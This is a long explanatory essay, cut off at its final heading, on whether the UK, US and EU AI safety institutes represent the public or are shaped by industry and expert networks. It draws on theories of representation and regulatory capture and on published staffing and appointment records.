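# Do Government AI Safety Institutes Represent the Public or Mainly Industry Experts?

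## What the institutes are and what representing the public would mean

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, in the week of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and other governments soon followed. The institutes concentrate on the most capable general-purpose models, which come from a few developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Few people outside those companies have worked on such models, so governments hired partly from the companies and partly from the small research community around them. The institutes, however, justify their work as protecting the wider public.

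### The UK, US and EU bodies

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had launched earlier in 2023. Its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. The document also said that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation", that it would not certify any system as safe, and that it would take no responsibility for decisions to release one.

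The department announced a new name, the AI Security Institute (AISI), on 14 February 2025. In *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement to Parliament, technology secretary Peter Kyle said the team worked on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and discrimination fell outside that remit. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) to AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which it saw as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI.

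AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. Andy Burnham's government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026, and the UK government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists AISI and AI strategy among the responsibilities that go to the Cabinet Office. AISI's own website still listed the old department as its home at the end of November. By its own figures, the institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

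The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency inside the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, that the institute was not a regulator because frontier models were so new and changeable that its staff had to be "nimble". In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month that the centre would stay within NIST.

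In the autumn of 2026 the centre was officially renamed a second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though NIST's pages still mix the two names and CAISI is more familiar. The change was probably caused by an executive order of 29 September 2026 on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. In the revised version of the page *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), NASA cites the same order as its reason for changing its vocabulary.

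CAISI is not yet established in law, and its funding and leadership are unsettled. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee unanimously backed a bill in June that would write the centre into law, rename it again and authorise $20 million a year for it. Congress had allowed it up to $10 million for 2026. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the work would cost. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, the centre hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

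Neither AISI nor CAISI can fine a company, block a model or demand to see one; developers give them access by agreement. By contrast, the EU AI Office's main job is to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that govern general-purpose models. The European Commission created the Office in early 2024 within its directorate for digital policy. Under the Act, the Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents, evaluate a model without the developer's consent, order changes, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers' duties under these rules began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later, so there is little enforcement to judge so far.

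Other governments placed their institutes in different kinds of organisation. Japan put its institute in a public information-technology agency in February 2024, and Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University that May. South Korea's opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics laboratory. Canada launched its own the same month under its industry ministry, with the same abbreviation, CAISI, as the later American one. France set up its institute in early 2025 to coordinate existing cybersecurity, computing and measurement agencies, without creating a new legal body. India announced a network of universities and research partners around the same time, and Australia followed in November 2025 with an institute inside its industry department. Most of these bodies, along with the British, American and EU ones, belong to what NIST now calls the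 International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which has also dropped the word "safety" from its name.

### What they claim about the public

The AI Security Institute describes its purpose as building an understanding of AI risks "to inform governments so they can keep the public safe". On this description, AISI informs ministers, who then act for the public's benefit. This is a claim to serve the public, and a doctor or a bridge inspector could make the same claim without claiming to speak for anyone. Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech as minister for AI, also promised protection when he called the safety of the British public his "non-negotiable priority".

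The 2023 founding paper went a little further. It described AISI as working "for the public interest" and called for governments to provide "publicly accountable evaluations". It suggested that the institute might build platforms to collect people's views on how developers train models and assess risks, and might offer the public a way to report harms. Both would let ordinary people contribute, but they were only examples, and the department did not commit to either.

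In the United States, the official description now puts less emphasis on the public. Kelly argued in 2024 that risks to national security and public safety were "a pretty core government function". *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's current page on the NIST website, describes it as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government". The page's statement of functions does not mention the public. It uses "represent" once, for representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece on the first renaming, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. That seems right about the emphasis but overstates the contrast a bit. Kelly also presented safety as a way to win trust and so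 speed up adoption, and the centre still tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

The case for asking whom the institutes represent rests mostly on their political choices about what to test first and how much danger to accept in exchange for what benefit. Whether a model helps a novice make a nerve agent is a question for chemists, and the answer doesn't depend on how the chemists were selected. But the decision to test for nerve agents before, say, effects on children or jobs depends on whose worries come first. AISI made a choice of this kind when it changed its priorities, which no experiment required it to do. The 2023 paper listed psychological harm and effects on democracy among the early priorities for evaluation, alongside weapons and loss of control, while Kyle's statement fifteen months later emphasised weapons and crime.

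### Pitkin's kinds of representation

*The Concept of Representation* (1967), by the American political theorist Hanna Pitkin, is the standard account of what it means to represent people. Pitkin argues that to represent people is to make them present in some sense when they are not literally there. A body can do this in several ways, and it can succeed in one while failing in another.

The first kind of representation is authorisation, in which people give someone the right to act for them, directly or through someone they elected. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office issued *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) in the names of the Prime Minister and the AI minister. British voters did not choose Leung, who had earlier led a policy team at OpenAI, but they elected the Parliament on which both politicians depend. The public therefore authorised her indirectly,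 through several steps.

Accountability means that a representative must answer afterwards to the people represented, or to someone acting for them, and can lose the job. In August 2026, Congress began to hold CAISI accountable on the public's behalf by asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The Associated Press still described the research as unpublished in November, so the questions had not produced much by then. However, NIST has opened a draft guide to one kind of test for public comment until February 2027.

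Pitkin thought both of these views were inadequate because one concerns only the start of a representative's term and the other only its end. A properly chosen official could still ignore everyone during the term.

Descriptive representation depends on representatives resembling the people they represent. Ireland's 2016 Citizens' Assembly, for example, had a judge as chair and 99 ordinary citizens, whom recruiters selected to mirror the electorate in age, sex, class and region. Pitkin objects that resemblance doesn't determine how people will act, so even a panel that matches the census perfectly might defer to a confident engineer.

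This leaves substantive representation, which Pitkin defined as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, comes close. Its staff crash-test cars, publish the results and set national standards, and its engineers aren't expected to be typical motorists. The agency also takes complaints from drivers and can open defect investigations in response. An agency needs something like this complaints system to meet the second half of Pitkin's definition. If it never listened to the public, it would be a poor representative in Pitkin's sense, even if it protected people expertly.

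Pitkin allowed responsive representatives to use their own judgement, and even to go against what people currently want, as long as they do not do so persistently without a good explanation in terms of those people's interests. An institute that studies bioweapons while the public worries about jobs can therefore still represent the public, but it owes the public an explanation for that choice.

These kinds of representation can also conflict, as in the current argument over CAISI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings will now change to suit the president or the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hopes for nonpartisan experts who make policy that "best serves the American public", which is substantive representation at a distance from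 politicians. But the president is the only person in this chain whom the whole country votes on, so on the authorisation view the new arrangement brings the centre closer to the public. Which view one prefers depends a good deal on whether one thinks companies can more easily influence elected politicians or insulated experts. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office raises the same question, though with less public argument.

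### Four groups behind the phrase "industry expert"

The term "industry experts" in the title question is just as ambiguous. People who complain that industry experts run the institutes may mean any of four groups, which have different things to gain or lose.

Current company employees have the most obvious interest, because the company still pays them. For example, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that staff at Scale AI, which sells testing services, worked with the US centre on a 600-question test of how much models help with chemistry that has both good and bad uses. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's head of policy said that policy decisions must stay with government. He also said that the company could build such tests "over and over again" in other fields, as a supplier could be expected to say.

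Former employees of AI companies no longer draw a salary from them, but they may keep shares, friends and habits of thought. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Kelly's head of safety, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and helped invent the training of models from human feedback. People leave companies for many reasons, including disagreement, so a person's former employer is not enough to show whether they favour the industry.

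A third group consists of researchers who never worked for a frontier developer but are funded by one or by its investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led an early investment round in Anthropic and has also funded a good deal of nonprofit safety research. Such grants are harder to see than employment at a developer. Even if they come with no instructions, they can influence which problems researchers in a young field take seriously.

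Independent specialists have none of these ties to companies. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in the middle of 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. But a career in intelligence also shapes a person's view of which dangers matter, and being independent of companies does not make a specialist a member of the general public.

The boundaries between the four groups are not exact. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor whom AISI listed as its chair in mid-2026, does not fit neatly into any of them. Separating the groups still prevents a common confusion, in which two people may both count correctly from the same staff list and get very different results. A critic who adds all four groups together can show that an institute is full of "industry" people, while a defender who counts only people on a company payroll will get a far smaller number.

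### The questions to put to each record

The evidence on whether an institute represents the public is scattered across staff lists, appointment notices, contracts, board memberships, consultation responses, test reports and opinion polls, each of which covers only part of the issue. Four questions, which follow Pitkin's distinctions fairly closely, can be asked of each source.

- Who is present? Staff lists and board memberships help here, if they give enough detail to tell the four groups apart.
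- Who chose them? A minister's appointment, an open competition and a company's decision to lend an employee are different sources of authority, even when they put the same person at the same desk.
- Whom do they answer to? The formal line may run to a minister while the next job, or the next model to test, depends on a company. AISI's two current directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, addressed themselves to the head of the government, as civil servants would.
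- Whose priorities are acted on? This is the hardest to answer from documents, because it means comparing what an institute tests, funds and publishes with what people outside it have said they want, and then finding out why the two agree or differ.

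## Theories of capture and what policy experts report

An institute's priorities can differ from the public's because of a small budget or an honest disagreement about which risks are worst. They can also differ because of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers a public body away from the public interest and towards its own. Most of the theory comes from studies of railways, airlines and banks, whose regulators could set prices or grant licences. AISI and CAISI can do neither, so a company that captured one of them would instead gain a lenient test, a result that stays private, or a government's apparent approval, which might make a law seem unnecessary.

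### How outsiders can capture a public body

The economist George Stigler described capture in 1971 as an exchange of favours. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can supply both. In return it wants rules that keep out competitors or keep prices high. Each firm gains a lot from such a rule while each customer loses only a little, so the firms organise and the customers mostly don't. Stigler's examples included the licensing of occupations and state weight limits for lorries. He concluded that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and run for its benefit. The law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) still relies on that conclusion in *Law Proofing the Future*.

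To look for such an exchange at an AI institute, an investigator following Stigler would compare lobbying registers, political donations, contracts and job offers with the dates of the decisions they might have bought. Yew and Judge (2025) state in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, citing a journalist's account, that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have supported AISI financially. The investigator would start with a payment like that, but would still have to find out what the companies got for it.

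The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in 2010 that companies can get the rules they want without offering officials anything. American agencies have to consider every submission they receive when they write a rule, and nothing limits how much a company can send. Wagner called it "information capture" when interest groups exploit this duty by overwhelming officials with complex material. The officials then take shortcuts, and groups without technical staff can no longer follow the argument. An AI institute's consultation files would reveal this, because they show who sent how much and whose points reached the final text.

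A testing body also has the opposite problem, since a developer knows far more about its own model than any outside tester and can withhold information. Consultation files wouldn't show this, but a comparison of what the testers requested with what they received would.

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, James Kwak (2014), another law professor, tries to explain why American bank regulators so often sided with the banks before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Some regulators may have hoped for jobs on Wall Street, but many seem to have sincerely believed that deregulation was good for the public. Kwak proposes an explanation he calls cultural capture, in which people more readily adopt the views of those they see as part of their own group, look up to, or know socially.

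Kwak's evidence for these tendencies comes largely from experiments. Trainee officers in the Swiss army, for example, trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another experiment, players offered more money to people the researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, even though the labels were in effect random. Kwak also describes a visit by staff of the new US consumer finance bureau to a large bank in 2010. When a bank executive introduced himself to an employee of the bank's regulator, mistaking the person for one of the visitors, the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

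Staff biographies, guest lists and co-authored papers would show whether an AI institute's staff have this kind of closeness to developers, but not whether it changed a decision. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that it did, because there is always another explanation for why someone holds a belief. The closest thing to proof might be internal notes showing that staff accepted a claim from a developer after questioning the same claim from a trade union or a charity.

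In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas described epistemic communities, which are networks of recognised experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, what counts as good evidence, what matters morally and what governments should do. His subject was how these experts influence policy, not capture. Governments ask them for advice when they face something they do not understand. The experts tell them what kind of problem it is, which narrows the range of possible answers. Some of the experts then take government posts, and their view becomes the usual official one. Haas had earlier studied the effort to clean up the Mediterranean, where the governments that gave ecologists some influence became the keenest supporters of pollution controls.

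A researcher could detect this process in an AI institute by tracing an idea, such as loss of control over AI, from the papers where it first appeared to the institute's first testing plan, and finding out who introduced it there. Early drafts and the names of the advisers who commented on them would be more useful than a staff list.

### The standard of proof

All four processes are plausible, which makes capture easy to allege. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard complain that scholars and journalists see capture behind almost any regulatory failure. They compare the usual evidence to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder. The quarrel is reason to suspect the son, but it isn't enough to convict him.

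Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who claims capture to show three things:

- what the public interest was, stated clearly enough that someone else could show the statement to be wrong;
- that policy moved away from it and towards the interest of the industry;
- that the industry acted on purpose to bring this about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

CAISI's decision to stop publishing its safety reports shows how demanding this is. On the first step, a critic could argue that publishing the results helps the public because customers and legislators can act on them, and an opponent could reply that some results would help attackers. The second step looks easier, although the critic would need to show that withholding the reports benefits the developers. There is very little evidence on the third step. The White House reportedly wanted informal reports,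 which would explain the decision even if no company had asked for secrecy. A letter or meeting note in which a developer pressed for it would strengthen the critic's case.

Someone who used to work for a company might favour it, but a former employer on a CV does not identify any policy that changed as a result. Even a long list of such CVs shows only that companies had an opportunity to influence policy. Evidence of capture would also require a decision that favoured the companies, a reason to think the decision was bad for the public, and some sign that the companies had used their connections to get it.

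Industry support for a rule also isn't enough to show capture, because companies can benefit from a policy by accident or because it is good for everyone. When AISI finds a security flaw in a model, the developer gets expert help and its customers get a safer product. Carpenter and Moss discuss an American limit on cotton dust in textile mills. Large firms stopped asking for changes to the limit once they had paid to comply, and the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued it as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia or public support for the limit would explain the firms' silence just as well.

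They admit that such a strict standard of proof will miss some real cases of capture. It probably misses more when a body works in private, as AI institutes often do, because proof of the industry's intentions would be in conversations that outsiders haven't heard. So a failure to prove that companies have captured an institute is weak evidence that they haven't.

Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation is less likely to count as capture when it comes through elected politicians than when an agency starts it by itself, because voters have had some chance to approve it. An elected administration made the Commerce Department's turn towards a "pro-innovation" centre in 2025. Companies may have encouraged it, but a critic alleging capture would have to separate their influence from the president's own programme.

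### What AI policy experts report

Because there is so little documentary evidence, researchers have asked people who watch the policy process. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, one of them with a group, held in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, and ten with think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

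| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Frame the problem, set priorities, supply default standards | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby and brief policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers who in turn influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for expertise or prestige | 7 |
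| Media capture | Influence journalists and their outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Send more than officials can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay or disrupt official work | 1 |

Five other channels each came up in three to six interviews: the revolving door, social relationships, group identity, public relations, and the capture of private auditors or standards bodies. It is a little surprising that interviewees mentioned the revolving door far less often than the framing of problems, because movement between companies and government is the easiest kind of influence to see. Only one interviewee raised the tactic Wagner describes of flooding officials with paper, pointing to the many industry comments on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST.

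Much of what the interviewees said about agenda-setting is relevant to the institutes, although few discussed institutes directly. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else and can always produce more. A policy expert at a British think tank worried that a political question in which many groups have a stake could become a technical discipline that excludes most of them. An AI ethics researcher complained that attention to the text and images that models generate had led to the neglect of police, military and surveillance uses. An institute that exists to run technical tests could have all these effects without any company pressuring it.

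Most of the interviewees thought that US policy on general-purpose AI was not captured at the time, though many disliked the amount of industry influence. Most said capture would mean weak rules or none, and only three talked about companies using rules against competitors. The interviewees also had trouble with the first of Carpenter and Moss's three steps. Asked what regulation should achieve, they gave 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

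The table gives the number of interviews in which someone called a channel important. It does not measure how often companies use the channel or whether it works, and a channel that operates quietly might well get a low score. Wei and colleagues found interviewees through lists of experts and personal referrals, so the sample isn't random. Showing everyone the same table probably also prompted some of the answers. The interviews reflect early 2024, when the US institute was only a few months old. None of the interviewees thought companies were trying at that time to achieve capture through the structure of government, for example by keeping an agency short of money.

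*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) draws its evidence from news articles about large global AI events. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the paper found 27 established patterns of corporate capture and likened the companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Its title is much bolder than anything Wei and colleagues conclude. News stories are good evidence that a company lobbied or hired an official, but they seldom show what the government would have done otherwise.

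### Testing as a substitute for binding rules

Yew and Judge suspect that testing AI models can serve AI companies even when the tests are honest. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about file-sharing software and copyright. A company can use technology to get around an existing law, or it can try to change what the law will be. Wu had lobbying in mind for the second, and Yew and Judge argue that AI safety work can also influence what the law will be.

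Their argument starts from the companies' own safety policies, which promise certain safeguards if tests show that a model has become dangerous. These promises are useful only if the tests are reliable, so companies describe the testing as rigorous science. But companies have also called the science immature when legislators wanted to act, as OpenAI did in 2023. A year later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote of California's proposed safety law, SB 1047, that the "nascency" of the field was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments then worked on improving the tests, and an institute's involvement makes the voluntary promises look more trustworthy, which weakens the case for a law.

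Yew and Judge fear that the institutes could persuade the public that private arrangements are good enough. They note that AISI often withholds both its results and what companies did about them, citing security and intellectual property. They also compare the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which had an incentive to rate bonds generously because the banks that issued the bonds paid them.

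The idea that weak oversight can protect an industry dates back to at least 1892, when the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied "the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen, although scholars have long quoted it as proof that the railways captured the commission.

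The same caution applies to Yew and Judge. They show that companies had a motive and made convenient arguments, but not that legislators would have passed binding rules if the institutes had not existed. The EU has both an AI Office and binding rules, so having such a body does not always prevent binding rules. A law that requires safe models needs a way to test them, so better tests might make legislation more likely. Yew and Judge say they are not arguing that evaluations fail to protect people.

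The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* offers a harsher reading. It treats the US institute's 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that the companies had persuaded the government to let industry expertise lead. They may have, but the institute had no power to demand access to models, so it would have signed similar agreements whether or not industry had captured it.

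### Capture by an expert network

Critics of AISI in particular often suspect capture by a group other than companies, namely the community of researchers, donors and activists who came to AI out of concern that it might kill everyone. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues studied this community in *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (2023), which takes the term "epistemic community" from Haas. They trace its ideas to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (which gives great weight to future generations) and the academic study of human extinction.

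Ahmed and colleagues examined four ways the community forms its views: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities both recruit people and produce the knowledge the community relies on. A student might read a forum, follow its career advice, win a prize for an essay on AI risk and go on to do research that the next student reads. Members then move into companies, universities and policy organisations, and privately funded fellowships have placed some in government.

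Ahmed and colleagues describe well how members of a group can come to agree with one another, but this doesn't establish that the group is wrong. Heart surgeons also train one another and share assumptions. The study did not measure the community's effect on any institute's decisions. It does give a reason to check whether people outside the network could change an institute's positions, particularly on which dangers to prioritize.

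Many members of the community want stricter rules than the companies do, which is a strong reply to the charge that they are a front for industry. One example is SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required documentation and reviews for the largest models. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, co-sponsored the bill, while large parts of the technology industry fought it. The governor vetoed it.

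The community also argues about capture. In a discussion of the online post *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, one commenter summed up the case for regulation by saying that it often goes wrong but that having none would be worse. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, replied that people who want regulation against extinction risks had not thought much about how capture could harm their cause.

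The reply about stricter rules rebuts a simple charge of industry capture, but a network can impose its own priorities while opposing every AI company. Carpenter and Moss allow for this in a footnote, saying that unions or activists may value something such as safety more than the public does and may bend regulation towards it. Kwak mentions the US Environmental Protection Agency, which people often cite as an agency that industry has not captured, but which others say has been captured by environmental groups. An AI institute full of worried researchers would be more like that agency than like the bank regulators.

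Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof is awkward here, however, because it requires an industry to knowingly push policy away from the public interest. People who sincerely believe that AI could end human life think they are serving the public, so they would almost never meet that condition, even if their influence on an institute were overwhelming. It seems better to judge a network by Pitkin's test for representatives, which is whether they respond to the people they act for and explain themselves when they disagree with them.

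Network influence and industry influence can also coincide. A developer might be content for an institute to study bioweapons if that left less time for copyright or working conditions, though the researchers who chose bioweapons may have done so for unrelated reasons. The two kinds of influence are easiest to tell apart on questions where researchers and companies want different things, such as compulsory testing or the publication of bad results. If an institute regularly sided with the researchers on those questions, it would be hard to argue that the companies controlled it.

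### The public-choice case against a central regulator

Some critics conclude that governments should not build a strong AI regulator. They draw on public choice, a branch of economics that assumes officials and politicians pursue their own interests, as other people do. Dickinson argues that a law written specially for AI would attract the best-organised lobby, big technology companies such as Google and Facebook, which would then help write the rules meant to restrain them. He also argues that officials would lack the detailed knowledge to write good rules for such a fast-changing technology. He would rather leave most problems to the general law on fraud, contracts and harm, which judges can adapt case by case.

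The philosopher Thomas Metcalf, in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), warns that AI safety rules are open to capture. They do seem easy to capture, because few people outside the largest developers can judge whether a technical requirement is workable or merely convenient for those who already meet it.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to a single central regulator partly because professions and other interest groups, as well as technology firms, could sway it. He proposes instead that governments authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers who choose to join. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

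When certifiers compete, a developer can shop for the most lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. But Wei and colleagues' interviewees described private bodies as among the targets of capture, and some interviewees doubted that AI auditors were independent of the companies they assess.

Carpenter and Moss would also dispute that a risk of capture is a reason not to regulate. They distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They think weak capture is common and usually calls for repair. Companies can also capture policy to loosen rules, which they call corrosive capture. Abolishing a regulator may therefore give the industry what it wanted. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had corrosive capture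 in mind. One economist at a US think tank thought the older worry about shutting out small competitors "just simply doesn't apply" when training a single model costs a billion dollars.

The public-choice argument fits the EU AI Office much better than it fits AISI or CAISI. The Office can restrict a model's sale, so a company might profit from persuading it to restrict a rival's. The British and American institutes cannot keep anyone out of the market, though a test they design with a large developer could become the standard that smaller firms must pay to meet.

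## Staffing records: who works at the institutes

Most of the people who design AISI's tests are civil servants, and British law requires the government to choose civil servants on merit through fair and open competition. Normally a department advertises a post, anyone eligible can apply, and a panel picks the best candidate. The rule goes back to Victorian reformers who wanted to stop ministers giving jobs to their friends, and is now in the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. It gives members of the public a chance to join the civil service, though it doesn't make the civil service resemble the public.

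### How AISI appoints people by exception

The Act also lets the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that enforces the rule, waive it where the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission's *Exceptions* page lists ten categories of exception, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills. Departments can usually make temporary appointments without asking the Commission first, and it audits them later. But they need its prior approval for anyone whose grade or salary reaches pay band 2 of the senior civil service, the level of a director. AISI pays some of its engineers that much, so under the usual procedure it would have needed separate approval for each one.

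AISI took this problem to the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, in 2024. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the people AISI wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The government argued that an exception was justified because the team had to start work quickly and nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills. The Commission agreed to try "class approvals", which cover several appointments of a defined kind before the department knows who it will appoint.

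AISI can use its class approval only for certain types of role, and it must give candidates several technical and behavioural interviews. It reports the appointments to the Commission, which publishes the names and job titles of appointees at or above the pay threshold. The pilot began with a small number of people, and the Commission raised the limit as AISI's reporting improved. The Commission now lets other organisations hire in the same way.

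The argument about scarce skills still seems right, but the argument about urgency is weaker now that AISI has about 200 staff than it was in 2024, when AISI was setting itself up.

The arrangement makes hiring less open because a department that uses an exception does not have to advertise the job. The conditions cover whether a candidate is good, but not who had the chance to apply. If the department relies on personal recommendations, people will hear about vacancies mostly through the forums, fellowships and friendships that Ahmed and colleagues found among AI safety researchers.

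AISI does advertise technical jobs. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page describes a process with a CV, a short statement, one or two skills tests and up to four interviews, so someone AISI appointed by exception may still have won the job against other applicants. The Civil Service Commission's *December 2025 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) includes a research scientist on a 24-month secondment to AISI's parent department, with a note that the person "went through fair and open competition". It is unclear from the entry whether the job was at AISI. The Commission's table of class approvals has no such notes for AISI's temporary appointments, so readers can't tell which of those jobs were advertised.

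Open competition also favours people who already work in government. *Civil service appointments down by 38%* (Markson, 2025) reports that 74% of the people who won externally advertised senior posts in 2024–25, in competitions chaired by a commissioner, were already civil servants. Exceptions to open competition may therefore bring in more outsiders than open competition does, even if those outsiders come from a small group.

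After public interest in several appointments, the Commission reviewed the exceptions that departments had made under their own powers in July and August 2024. It was largely satisfied, but asked departments to justify each exception more clearly and to have more than one stage of sign-off. When it followed up from December 2025, about half of the organisations had adopted all six of its recommendations and the rest had adopted them partly. The review covered the whole civil service, so it offers only general reassurance about AISI.

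### Fifteen appointments in the 2025 record

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2*, for April to September 2025, shows the new system in use. It lists 33 appointments across government, 15 of them at AISI. All 15 are temporary appointments for 24 months, and none is recorded as a loan from a company. The other 18 are all secondments, mostly of lawyers from law firms to the competition regulator.

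| Kind of post | Job titles | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software engineering | Software engineer (two), software engineering lead, software engineering manager | 4 |
| Research engineering | Research engineer (two), lead research engineer for societal impacts | 3 |
| Research and data science | Research lead, senior research scientist, data scientist for societal resilience | 3 |
| Heads of teams | Head of testing, head of alignment (making models behave as their makers intend) | 2 |
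| Other technical posts | Technical engagement lead, technical programme manager, chief information security officer | 3 |

Most of these people count as senior only because of their pay. The Commission includes anyone whose salary reaches the threshold, whatever their grade. A civil service director's pay started at £100,000 in 2026. AISI's technical staff pass that figure at the third of five pay levels, which probably explains why ordinary software engineers appear alongside heads of teams.

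The count of 15 includes six appointments that AISI notified to the Civil Service Commission on 24 October 2025, more than three weeks after the stated period ended, so strictly only nine belong to that period. The same six people may also appear in the Commission's next table, for October 2025 to March 2026, so adding the two tables could count them twice.

The Commission's official table gives the name, job title and length of appointment of each of the 15 people at AISI, but not their previous employers. It therefore can't be used to work out how many came from frontier developers, other technology firms, universities, non-profits or government. Public CVs could fill many of the gaps, but the results would depend on which past jobs are counted. Someone who spent six years at a university and then one at OpenAI would go under "developer" in a count of last employers, but under both "university"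 and "developer" in a count of all past employers. The Commission could make classification much easier by adding a column for previous employers.

Classifying all 15 people correctly would still reveal little about AISI as a whole. They make up less than a tenth of the staff and are not typical, because the table leaves out anyone who earned less than the threshold or was hired through ordinary competition. It also leaves out people whose names the government keeps confidential, which could matter at an institute that works with the intelligence agencies.

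The public record contains much less about appointments below the threshold. The main evidence comes from two freedom of information requests to AISI's parent at the time, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Response* (2024) to the first counted 16 appointments by exception across the department in July and August 2024. DSIT called this number typical, partly because AISI was hiring people on short contracts for skills the civil service lacked. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to the second request covers 4 July to 19 August and lists 15 people, although its covering text says 14. Five were technical staff at AISI, all below the senior civil service, and the department withheld their names. These figures can't be combined with the 2025 table to show a trend, because the second response covers middle grades over six weeks and the table covers high earners over six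 months.

### Who leads AISI

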